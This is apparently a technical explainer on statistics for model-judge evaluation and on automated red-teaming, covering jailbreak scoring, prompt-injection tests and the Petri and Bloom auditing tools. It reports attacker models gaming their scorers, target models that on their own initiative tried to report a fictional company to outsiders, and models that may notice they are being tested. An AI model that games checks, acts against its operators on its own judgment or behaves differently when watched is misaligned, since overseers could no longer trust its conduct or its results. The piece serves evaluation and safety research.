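The first term is the variance of the judge's verdicts divided by $N$, which is small because judge labels are cheap enough to collect in bulk. The second term is the variance of the human-minus-judge difference divided by $n$. With human labels alone, the variance would be $\sigma_h^2/n$, so the judge helps only if the difference varies less from reply to reply than the human verdicts do.

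*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the judge's verdicts do not depend on the human labels used for the correction. An evaluator who chose the judge's prompt by testing it on those 200 labels would need new labels for the correction.

### A case with 200 human labels

Suppose people label 200 replies, and the judge labels the same 200 and 10,000 others. People and the judge each approve 60% of replies and agree on 85%. Because their approval rates are equal, their disagreements split evenly, so the judge wrongly approves 7.5% of all replies and wrongly rejects another 7.5%.

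If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the variance of a human verdict is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and so is the judge's. The human-minus-judge difference is 0 on 85% of replies, 1 on 7.5% and −1 on 7.5%, which gives a variance of 0.15. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{0.24}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.15}{200} = 0.000774$$

Reaching this precision with human labels alone would take 0.24 / 0.000774, or about 310 labels, and the 10,000 judge labels replaced about 110 of those.

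The evaluator can do better by giving the judge less weight, a refinement introduced in *PPI++* (2023):

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{h}_n + \lambda(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

A weight $\lambda$ of 1 gives the original method, and 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(h, f)}{(1 + n/N)\,\sigma_f^2} = \frac{0.165}{1.02 \times 0.24} = 0.67$$

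This lowers the variance to 0.000644.

| Method | 95% interval | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | ±6.8 points | 200 |
| With 10,000 judge labels, full weight | ±5.5 points | 310 |
| With 10,000 judge labels, tuned weight | ±5.0 points | 373 |

Adding more judge labels would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would make each human label worth at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ human labels used without the judge, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. When humans and the judge approve the same share of replies, $\rho$ equals Cohen's kappa, which is 0.69 here. The limit is therefore 1.90, which makes the whole human sample worth at most 379 labels.

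Even at 85% agreement, the judge replaces less than half of the human work. The next table gives the most a human label can be worth at other agreement rates, again with balanced errors.

| Agreement | Both approve 60% | Both approve 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.9 | 1.03 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 24 | 9.3 |

The right-hand column is closer to safety testing, where a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time saves almost nothing.

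### The factor-of-two limit

New models are often better than the models that judge them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge can then save at most half the human labels. Let $b$ be the evaluated model's true score, such as the share of its answers that are correct, and let $a$ be the judge's agreement rate with the true verdicts. If

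$$0.5 \le a \le b$$

then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, and each human label is worth at most two.

The proof first shows that no other unbiased method can give a more precise estimate from the same data than the tuned estimator does. It then shows that the condition keeps the correlation low. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time. The judge makes as many mistakes as the model, so when it marks an answer wrong, there is a good chance that the judge is mistaken.

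The limit can be much lower. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no questions against its own answers, and the new models get right everything the judge does and more. The judge marks every extra correct answer wrong, so it ranks these models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. Dorner and colleagues show that each human label is then worth at most 1.125 labels used without the judge.

They also calculated the limit from real scores. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often well below two. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. This fits GPT-4's 85% agreement with raters on clear wins, for which the formula gives 1.96 at a win rate of 50%.

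The theorem assumes yes-or-no verdicts, human labels on a random sample and an unbiased estimate. Its most restrictive assumption is that the judge's agreement with people is no higher than the model's score. The case with 200 labels doesn't meet this assumption, because agreement was 85% and the approval rate was 60%. Many comparisons between chatbots don't meet it either, since win rates are often near 50%. In those cases, a judge could reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if it agreed with people often enough.

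The assumption also fails when judging is much easier than answering, for example when the judge has a reference solution. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Better judges alone won't remove the limit for new models, because the limit depends on how the judge compares with the model it is judging.

Replacing the judge's yes-or-no verdicts with probabilities helps a little. When Llama 3.1 405B gave the probability that each MMLU answer was correct, each human label was worth more than it was with yes-or-no verdicts. For evaluating Llama 3 70B, a somewhat weaker model than the judge, one human label was worth slightly more than two used without a judge. For the stronger Claude 3.5, the figure stayed below two.

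### How many labels to collect

Evaluators can use the same mathematics to plan a study. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes treating human ratings as the quantity the study is trying to estimate and model ratings as auxiliary data. The judge rates every item and people rate a random subset. Let $n^*$ be the number of human ratings the study would need without a judge, and $N$ the number of items the judge rates. Rearranged, Kim's formula for the number of human ratings needed is

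$$n = \frac{n^*(1 - \rho^2)}{1 - \rho^2 n^*/N}$$

A study that would otherwise need 200 human ratings needs only 65 if a judge with a $\rho^2$ of 0.7 rates 2,000 items. Having the judge rate more items can't reduce that number below 60. However, a $\rho^2$ of 0.7 requires close agreement. If people and the judge each approve 60% of items, they have to agree on about 92% of all items. The judge in the earlier case, with 85% agreement, would reduce the 200 ratings only to about 111.

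The evaluator has to estimate $\rho^2$ from a pilot study, and an estimate that is too high leaves the main study with too few human ratings. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives rules of thumb from simulations. A judge is worth using if its $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge with 85% agreement has a $\rho^2$ of 0.47, just above the 0.4 threshold. Arawjo's software doesn't report statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

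A different correction uses the judge's two error rates. Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of good answers it accepts, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of bad answers it rejects. If the judge accepts a share $\hat{p}$ of all answers, the corrected score is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and accepts 66% of answers, the corrected score is 60%. The correction formula dates from 1978 and was designed for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds confidence intervals. In one example, about 200 human labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points.

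That example is unusually favourable because the judge accepts 30% of answers, which corrects to a score of exactly zero, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off. At a true score of 60%, Lee and colleagues' variance formula implies that correcting the same judge would take about 560 human labels for a 10-point interval, while using human raters alone would take about 370. Lee and colleagues recognise that their method beats human-only rating only under some conditions.

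Unlike prediction-powered inference, this method still works if the test contains a different share of good answers from the labelled sample, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. It also suits safety limits, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the error rates to adjust the limit. Suppose a company wants fewer than 5% of replies to be harmful, and its judge flags 80% of harmful replies and 10% of harmless ones. The judge would flag 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13.5% of replies from a chatbot exactly at the limit, so the company would compare the share of replies flagged with 13.5%.

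### Separate labels for each system

Evaluators could save labels by measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every system they test, but Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that they can then pick the wrong winner. Fiedler measures a judge's quality with Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

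On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when judging Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 when judging Gemma 3 12B's, so a single correction can't fit both. In one of Fiedler's MMLU-Pro comparisons, a shared correction put the less accurate model ahead with high confidence. In his simulations, the shared correction was worse than no correction when the difference in J was large enough.

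The tuned version of prediction-powered inference was much more reliable, but it needs human labels for each system. At 200 labels per system, comparing ten chatbots requires 2,000 human labels. Fiedler suggests reusing a correction only after checking that J is similar for the models involved. That check also requires labels for each model.

### Choosing which items people label

Evaluators can have people label a larger share of the items on which the judge is unreliable. In one of Kim's examples, the judge's $\rho^2$ is 0.8 in one group of 500 items and 0.3 in another. To match the precision of 200 human ratings without a judge, the design with the fewest human ratings uses 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Such designs usually save little compared with sampling both groups at the same rate. The largest saving in Kim's examples was 12.9%, when $\rho^2$ was 0.8 in one group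 and 0.1 in the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the saving was barely 2%.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of using fewer human labels to find out whether a judge is reliable. The judge and several other models score every item. A program then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one where the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement on the full set. People label only that subset.

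On 15 datasets, this method reduced the average error in the estimated reliability by 18.7% compared with labelling a random subset, and it needed 32.5% fewer human labels to reach the same accuracy. In one medical case it saved \$1,041.67 in experts' time. The method assumes that if the models' agreement on a subset is typical, the judge's agreement with people on that subset is typical too. It also gives up the guarantee of an unbiased estimate, a tradeoff Unell and colleagues consider worthwhile when there are so few labels that an unbiased estimate would be very imprecise. Because the subset is not a simple random sample, an evaluator can't assume that prediction-powered inference will work with the same labels.

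### Checking agreement and dropping the humans

Most evaluators instead collect some human labels, check that the judge agrees with them often enough, and then report the judge's scores alone. Kim criticises this practice because evaluators often choose the labelled items for convenience, rarely justify how many they chose, and leave the human ratings out of the final result. The alternative annotator test is a more rigorous check, but it too only tests whether the judge can be trusted. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on informal fixes such as combining several prompts.

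*BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased reasoning in language models, checked its judge fairly carefully. Two people labelled 100 samples of model reasoning, and the researchers used some of these to choose a judge and the rest to test it. They dropped two categories on which the judge's kappa was below 0.3. Two of the categories they kept had kappas between 0.30 and 0.46. If kappa is close to the correlation in those two categories, $\rho^2$ is roughly 0.1 to 0.2, at or below the level Arawjo considers too poor to use.

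Even high agreement doesn't rule out a large bias. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge with 85% agreement can score one system up to 15 points too high and another up to 15 points too low. Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was almost perfect, probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when a judge has little random error. In one demonstration, a judge with "substantial agreement" produced a clear but false result, even though the researchers in the scenario had combined several judges and tested them on separate data.

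A one-time check may be enough for low-stakes work, or when one system is far ahead, but it is much weaker support for a claim that one chatbot beats another by two points. If the evaluator drew the labelled items at random and did not use them to choose the judge, the same labels can correct the final score without further human work. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapted this correction to search results and tried it in a live comparison of two versions of a product. Some evaluators already keep people involved after the first check. Bing, for example, has people label new samples every week.

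## How models write and score adversarial tests

In automated red-teaming, an attacking model writes tests, a scorer rates the target model's replies, and the scores shape the next round of tests. The scorer is either a model judge or a classifier, which is usually a smaller model that outputs only a probability, such as the probability that a reply is offensive. Researchers can show the attacking model its most successful tests as examples, or train it further to write more tests like them.

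### Attacks written by crowd workers

The largest early collection of human attacks comes from Anthropic. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowd workers write 38,961 attacks on chatbots of several types and sizes. In each attack, a worker talked with a chatbot and tried to make it say something harmful. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Most workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic paid \$7.50 to \$9.50 for five conversations, or less than \$2 per attack.

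The workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful. About 50 of them wrote 80% of the attacks. Some reused one template and changed a few words, since they earned more by finishing tasks quickly.

A model already did part of the scoring. Anthropic used the workers' choices between replies to train a preference model, which gave each reply a harmlessness score, and the researchers took the lowest score in each conversation. By this measure, chatbots trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. Anthropic had trained those chatbots to get high scores from a preference model of the same kind, so the preference model was not a neutral scorer.

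The workers' ratings weren't a reliable standard either. Ganguli and colleagues had three new reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks on the largest chatbots. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker, measured with Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers counted only ratings of 3 or 4 as success. In some attacks, workers asked for technical information, such as how to make weapons or drugs, and the researchers did not know whether the workers could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

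### Tests written by a language model

Several months earlier, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind had replaced the human attackers with a model. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, they tested a chatbot that ran on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and also used Gopher to write the tests. A much smaller version of Gopher scored the replies. The researchers had trained it to recognise offensive replies using a dataset of conversations between chatbots and paid human attackers. The method therefore still depended on human work, but the researchers could run it as often as they liked without needing more.

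They compared four ways of generating questions:

1. In zero-shot generation, Gopher continued a list of questions to ask someone, with no examples to follow. The researchers collected 500,000 different questions this way.
2. In few-shot generation, the prompt also contained five of these questions, chosen mostly from those that had drawn offensive replies.
3. In supervised learning, the researchers trained Gopher on the successful zero-shot questions.
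4. In reinforcement learning, they trained it further by rewarding each new question according to how offensive the reply was.

The chance of choosing a question for the few-shot prompts was proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive and $T$ controls how strongly the choice favours questions with higher $r$. With $T = 0.1$, a question whose reply scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one whose reply scored 0.1. With $T = 1$, it would have been only about twice as likely.

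The reward in reinforcement learning was $-\log(1 - r)$, which is 0.7 when the classifier gives a reply a 50% chance of being offensive, 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. The researchers also penalized Gopher for drifting too far from how it wrote before this training. The table shows what happened as they weakened the penalty. They measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which applies BLEU's word-overlap formula to questions from the same method. A higher score means the questions are more alike.

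| Method | Replies classified as offensive | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.40 | 13.9% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.30 | 42.3% | 84.4 |

The zero-shot questions had a low success rate, but there were so many of them that they produced 18,444 failures. Reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty produced questions that succeeded more than ten times as often, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because training had often rewarded Gopher for asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible.

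These success rates depend on the classifier, which was right about 84.5% of the time on conversations from the dataset of human attacks. When offensive replies are rare, even a more accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 2% of replies are offensive, and the classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. The flagged replies will then include 1.8% of all replies that are offensive and 1.96% that are harmless. Together that is about 3.8%, close to the zero-shot figure, and more than half of it is false alarms. Perez and colleagues recommend that people or other classifiers check the flagged replies if the first classifier raises many false alarms.

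The attacker didn't need to be a large model. A 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher drew offensive replies to 4.3% of its zero-shot questions, slightly more than the full model, and its questions were more varied. So even in 2022, computing power was probably not the main obstacle to writing tests automatically. Reliable scoring was harder, because the classifier covered only one kind of harm and needed labelled conversations for training.

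A simple program could score some harms. The DeepMind researchers searched 100,000 replies for phone numbers and found them in 3,206. They also found that 1,709 of the 500,000 replies contained a run of 13 words that appeared in Gopher's training data. Programs like these take little compute and are consistent, but they cannot account for context. For example, a search for phone numbers flags a suicide helpline's number whether the chatbot gives it to someone who needs it or harmfully presents it as its own.

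Models could also generate the categories to test. Gopher produced 10,000 names of groups of people, which the researchers inserted into question templates to test whether the chatbot's replies were more offensive about some groups than others. This revealed differences that a short handwritten list might have missed, but the names also included "people who like brunch" and "Gnomes". The researchers advised using the results only to find possible biases for people to review.

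In another experiment, Gopher held conversations with the chatbot of up to eight turns on each side, which revealed patterns that single-question tests would have missed. The chatbot's replies tended to become more offensive as a conversation went on, and a run of offensive replies made another one more likely.

In December 2022, Perez and another group of colleagues extended the idea from attacks to ordinary test questions. Language models wrote questions about a model's views and behaviour, along with the answers that would reveal a given trait. Other models filtered the questions, and human raters checked samples for relevance and correct labels. These raters checked the test, whereas the crowd workers at Anthropic had written the attacks and rated the replies.

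### Why successful attackers repeat themselves

An attacker rewarded only for success has no reason to vary its tests. Suppose one kind of attack works 95% of the time and another 90%. If the attacker uses the first with probability $p$, its expected success rate is

$$0.95p + 0.90(1 - p)$$

This is highest when $p$ is 1, so training pushes the attacker to drop the second kind. A developer would rather know about both weaknesses, because fixing only the one the attacker kept exploiting would leave the other in place.

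*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) deals with this by splitting the task in two. First, a language model writes a long, varied list of goals or takes them from an existing set of human attacks. Then a separate attacker learns to achieve whichever goal it receives. Each goal comes with its own yes-or-no question for a model judge. If the goal is to make the target urge the user to exercise every day, the question is whether the reply urges daily exercise. The attacker's reward is the probability the judge gives to "yes".

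This made it possible to test for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or other outside source make a model do something its user did not request. A judge with a separate question for each goal can score these tests, but no general classifier can, because urging someone to exercise is a fault in one conversation and good advice in another.

Having many goals did not make the attacks different enough. The attacker still tended to use the same style for all of them, so the researchers let it make several attempts at each goal and rewarded it for departing from its earlier ones. For attempt $p_T$, the reward for variety is

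$$R_{\text{variety}} = 1 - \max_{t < T} \text{sim}(p_t, p_T)$$

where $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two attacks are. It compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. Two attacks on the same goal will always look somewhat alike, so the researchers first removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goals. What remained mostly represented style.

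The attacker then learned to collect this reward easily by adding arbitrary text to its attacks. The researchers added a penalty for length and, for the first attempt, a reward for staying close to a given example. They multiplied the parts of the reward together so that the attacker could not do well by neglecting one of them. Suppose an attack scores 0.9 for success but only 0.05 for variety, because it nearly copies an earlier one. Its reward is 0.045, ignoring the other terms. A new kind of attack that scores 0.5 for success and 0.6 for variety earns 0.30. Adding the scores would have given 0.95 and 1.10, so the attacker would have had much less incentive to vary its attacks.

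Beutel and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, with attackers about the size of GPT-3.5. The table gives the results for attempts to obtain unsafe replies. The researchers used OpenAI's moderation classifier to determine whether an attack had succeeded. Higher variety scores mean the attacks differed more. The curiosity method, from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), penalises attacks that resemble those from earlier in training.

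| Attacker | Success rate | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity method | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, rewarded for variety of style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

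The attacker rewarded for variety of style had a success rate 17 points lower than the one rewarded for success alone, but its attacks were far more varied. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers trained each attacker only three times and the results varied a lot between runs. The curiosity method's success rate had a margin of error of 42 points.

The results for unsafe replies have a larger problem. When the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it achieved its assigned goal, the success rate was 15% for the attacker trained on one attempt and 3% for those trained on several. The attackers had mostly ignored their goals and learned to trigger the moderation classifier. Half of the reward for success came from that classifier and half from the question about the goal, so an attacker could earn half by drawing any unsafe reply.

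The prompt injection test is stronger evidence for the method, because its only measure of success was the question about the goal. The untrained attacker achieved 2% of its goals. Training with separate goals raised this to 32%, and the two versions with several attempts reached 42% and 35%. Overall variety barely changed, ranging from 0.20 to 0.23 across the four attackers.

Variety is difficult to measure. The curiosity method's attacks scored reasonably well, but they looked fairly uniform when the researchers read them. *DiveR-CT* (2024) points out that rewards based on an attacker's past tests can encourage variety at first but work less well as training continues.

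### Attacks on the scorer

An attacker can raise its success rate by finding faults in the scorer instead of the target. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* presents one clear example of this as a successful attack. The attacker asked a Llama 2 chatbot how to find out whether a cat was a good friend, and the chatbot replied politely that cats cannot be friends with humans because they are not sentient. The reply is odd and arguably wrong but hardly abusive, yet the classifier gave it a 98.7% probability of being toxic.

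A mistake like this would affect a few replies in an ordinary evaluation, but in a training loop it earns the attacker nearly the highest possible reward, so later tests are likely to include more innocent questions about pets. The reported success rate then rises even though the target behaves no worse. Rewarding variety doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can find many different ways to cause classifier errors.

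Beutel and colleagues consider this an open problem. They saw some informal evidence that narrow questions about specific goals were harder to exploit than a general classifier. Evaluators can also score the final attacks with a judge that was not used in training, or have people read a random sample of the attacks counted as successes. Human review is more reliable if the two judges are likely to make the same mistakes.

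### Auditors that hold whole conversations

Newer systems often prompt a capable general model instead of training a special attacker. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes attacks by prompted Gemini models, with both prompted and fine-tuned models as judges. A developer can redirect such an attacker to another kind of harm by rewriting its instructions.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) applies this approach to long conversations in which the target may also use tools. A researcher briefly describes a situation to test. A model called the auditor then plays the user, invents tools for the target and makes up their results. If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another. A model judge reads the finished transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user or attempts at self-preservation.

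One set of tests placed the target model inside a fictional company and let it discover wrongdoing during routine work. Some models tried to report the company to outsiders. In one variation, the company was secretly dumping clean water into the ocean, which the documents described as harmless, and some models still sometimes tried to report it. Anthropic took this as a sign that the models were responding partly to the story's narrative pattern. A single question and answer could hardly have revealed this behaviour, because the target had to read files, assess what it found and decide to act.

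Petri's first large trial used 111 written situations and 14 target models. Five models took turns as auditor, which gave 555 conversations per target and 7,770 in total. The same five models then judged every conversation, so each target received 2,775 sets of scores. Petri also saves researchers time. Anthropic once spent more than an afternoon building an evaluation of how much models depend on their written reasoning, and rebuilding it with Petri took about 15 minutes.

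People still had to supply the ideas for tests. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic situations but good at varying ones that people had written. Some auditor models were also unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the target in about 10% of conversations and made at least one faulty tool call in about 30%.

The judge first collects relevant quotations from the transcript, then uses them to write its summary and justify its scores. This made it less likely to invent details. The researchers also noticed that judges sometimes disregarded their instructions and marked a transcript as misaligned when something else in it seemed noteworthy. Adding vaguer categories, such as "disappointing behavior", appeared to reduce this because the judge could record such observations there instead.

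Anthropic gave limited evidence of how accurate these judges were. In preliminary tests, when a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. This inconsistency limits accuracy, because if the correlation between repeats is 0.8, a single score's correlation with a perfect measure can be at most about $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.89$. Averaging several scores raises that limit. Anthropic gave no figure for agreement with human raters and advised users to read a sample of transcripts themselves.

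The judges also differed in ways that random error does not explain. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but its ratings of other companies' models were closer to theirs. The smaller o4-mini tended to give either a 1 or a 10, and it underrated serious problems. Averaging over the five judges does not fully remove such biases. Two judges came from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from Google, so models from other developers had no judge from their own family that might favour them.

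A low score can also mean that the target recognised the test. Auditors didn't write like people, even when told to imitate casual typing. They asked 5.8 times as many questions per message as real users and used the word "curious" 233 times as often. Some situations contained outdated details or were implausible. Anthropic thinks Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested made some of its scores slightly too low, especially in extreme situations.

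Anthropic later released an add-on for Petri that runs the tests with the instructions and surrounding software a model has in real use. By then Anthropic had used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute was using it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to give outsiders more reason to trust the results.

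### Bloom and its checks against people

Petri is meant for finding unexpected behaviour. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) built a separate tool, *Bloom*, to measure how often a known behaviour occurs, and Anthropic has since integrated it with Petri. The researcher describes the behaviour, and one model works out what would count as an example of it. A model then writes many situations that might bring the behaviour out, another plays them through with the target, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

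The first release tested 16 models for four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation. It included three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 in total. Gupta and colleagues say the four tests took only a few days to design and generate.

They checked the judges against people more directly than Anthropic had with Petri. After settling on the judge's instructions, they labelled 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score the same ones. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had 0.75. These two models may have led the others partly because the researchers had refined the instructions by studying the two models' mistakes.

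This is a good result for Opus 4.1, but 40 transcripts is a small sample. The approximate 95% interval for its correlation is 0.74 to 0.93. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with three or four transcripts per behaviour on average, which is too few to show whether the judge was reliable on any particular one. A rank correlation also can't show whether a judge is too strict. If the judge scored every transcript two points higher than people did, the correlation would be perfect, but too many conversations would pass the threshold of 7. The researchers partly addressed this by sorting the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 and the human raters agreed most consistently at the two ends of the scale.

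The researchers also tested Bloom without using human scores. They gave ten models secret instructions to behave unusually, such as by forming emotional bonds with users, and checked whether Bloom could distinguish them from the same models without the instructions. It succeeded for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one, so Bloom had probably measured that behaviour correctly too. This is a fairly easy test, because models that follow an explicit instruction may be easier to catch than models that picked up a bad habit in training.

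The results also depended on which model played the situations through with the target. One planted behaviour was a tone that grew more cheerful during the conversation. With most models conducting the conversation, the altered target scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary one, but with GPT-5 the gap was only about 1 point, even though the target and the judge were the same. An evaluator using only GPT-5 could have concluded that the behaviour was nearly absent, however accurate the judge was.

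## What automated and human red teams each find

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a scorer counts as successful. This rate is a fair way to compare people with automated methods only if both attack the same targets and the scorer makes few mistakes. Many attacks are jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. A model that stops refusing may still write nothing harmful, so it isn't always obvious whether a jailbreak has worked.

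### How well harm classifiers match human labels

Early jailbreak studies often counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. *HarmBench* (2024), which combines a set of harmful requests with a classifier for the replies, tested such phrase matching on about 600 replies that people had labelled. Phrase matching agreed with the human labels 69.9% of the time. The figure was 66.9% for Llama Guard (a general safety classifier), 88.4% for a GPT-4 judge and 93.2% for HarmBench's own classifier.

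In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had five people rate 1,361 replies and put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching scored replies 0.48 higher than the human raters did on average, while HarmBench's classifier and the researchers' own rubric each scored them only about 0.01 higher. Phrase matching also tended to reverse the human ranking of 17 jailbreak methods, with a rank correlation of −0.39. Jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training tended to make the model less capable, so many replies that weren't refusals were useless to an attacker.

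HarmBench and StrongREJECT, the benchmark by Souly and colleagues, define success differently. HarmBench counts a reply as a success if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the code it wrote doesn't run. StrongREJECT gives full marks only for specific and convincing information. A classifier could therefore match one project's human labels closely and do worse on the other's.

### A 5% false-positive rate when 1% of replies are harmful

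About half the replies in HarmBench's validation set were ones its classifier had flagged. Harmful replies from a well-defended chatbot may be far rarer. Suppose a red team collects 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful, and its scorer catches 90% of the harmful ones but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The number of flagged replies is

$$100 \times 0.90 + 9{,}900 \times 0.05 = 90 + 495 = 585$$

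The team would report a success rate of 5.85%, almost six times the true rate, and 85% of the flagged replies would be harmless. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the same scorer would be right 92.5% of the time, about as good as HarmBench's classifier.

False positives also hide progress. If the developer halved the number of harmful replies, the reported rate would fall only from 5.85% to 5.43%. The team could correct the figure using the scorer's error rates, but only if it knew them very precisely. If the false-positive rate were really 6% and the team assumed 5%, the corrected estimate would be 2.2% instead of the true 1%.

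The problem gets worse when a target counts as broken after a single flagged reply. If every reply is harmless and the scorer wrongly flags each one with an independent 5% chance, the probability of at least one false alarm in $k$ attempts is $1 - 0.95^k$. That is 34% after 8 attempts and 99.4% after 100. A program that makes 100 attempts would therefore appear to break a safe model far more often than a person who stops after 8.

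*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar effect in practice. One of the attacks it tested makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, that attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

The same study collected 6,642 human labels and found that four safety judges did little better than guessing on a balanced sample. The test was harder than judging all replies, because people labelled only those that StrongREJECT's classifier had already flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals that are easy to judge. But flagged replies are the ones counted as successful attacks, and by the study's counts people judged only 1,437 of them (22%) to be harmful. The study swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.

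### Checks from 2026

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight scorers on 1,040 replies from two older Llama models. The scorers all agreed on 928 replies, but the 112 they disagreed on included 39 of the 48 that a researcher had labelled harmful.

The table combines error rates from this study with those of two safety benchmarks. The last column applies these rates to a test in which 1% of replies are harmful. The samples differ, so the table can't show which scorer is best overall.

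| Scorer | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed | Share of flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching (Wan and colleagues) | 2.7% | 15% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Wan and colleagues) | 2.0% | 6% | 32% |
| HarmBench classifier (Wan and colleagues) | 0.6% | 44% | 48% |
| OpenAI Moderation (Wan and colleagues) | 4.5% | 73% | 6% |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) | 2.3% | 24% | 25% |
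| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) | 37.9% | 16% | 2% |

A scorer can get the total about right while flagging the wrong replies. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 58 replies, close to the true 48, but 45 of its flags were wrong. It also made Llama-3 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-2 (7.7% against 3.5%), mostly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. HarmBench's classifier ranked them the other way round (1.9% for Llama-3 against 4.4% for Llama-2), largely because it missed fake news and fake reviews. The human labels showed no clear difference between the models, but they came from one person, and someone else might have judged some replies differently.

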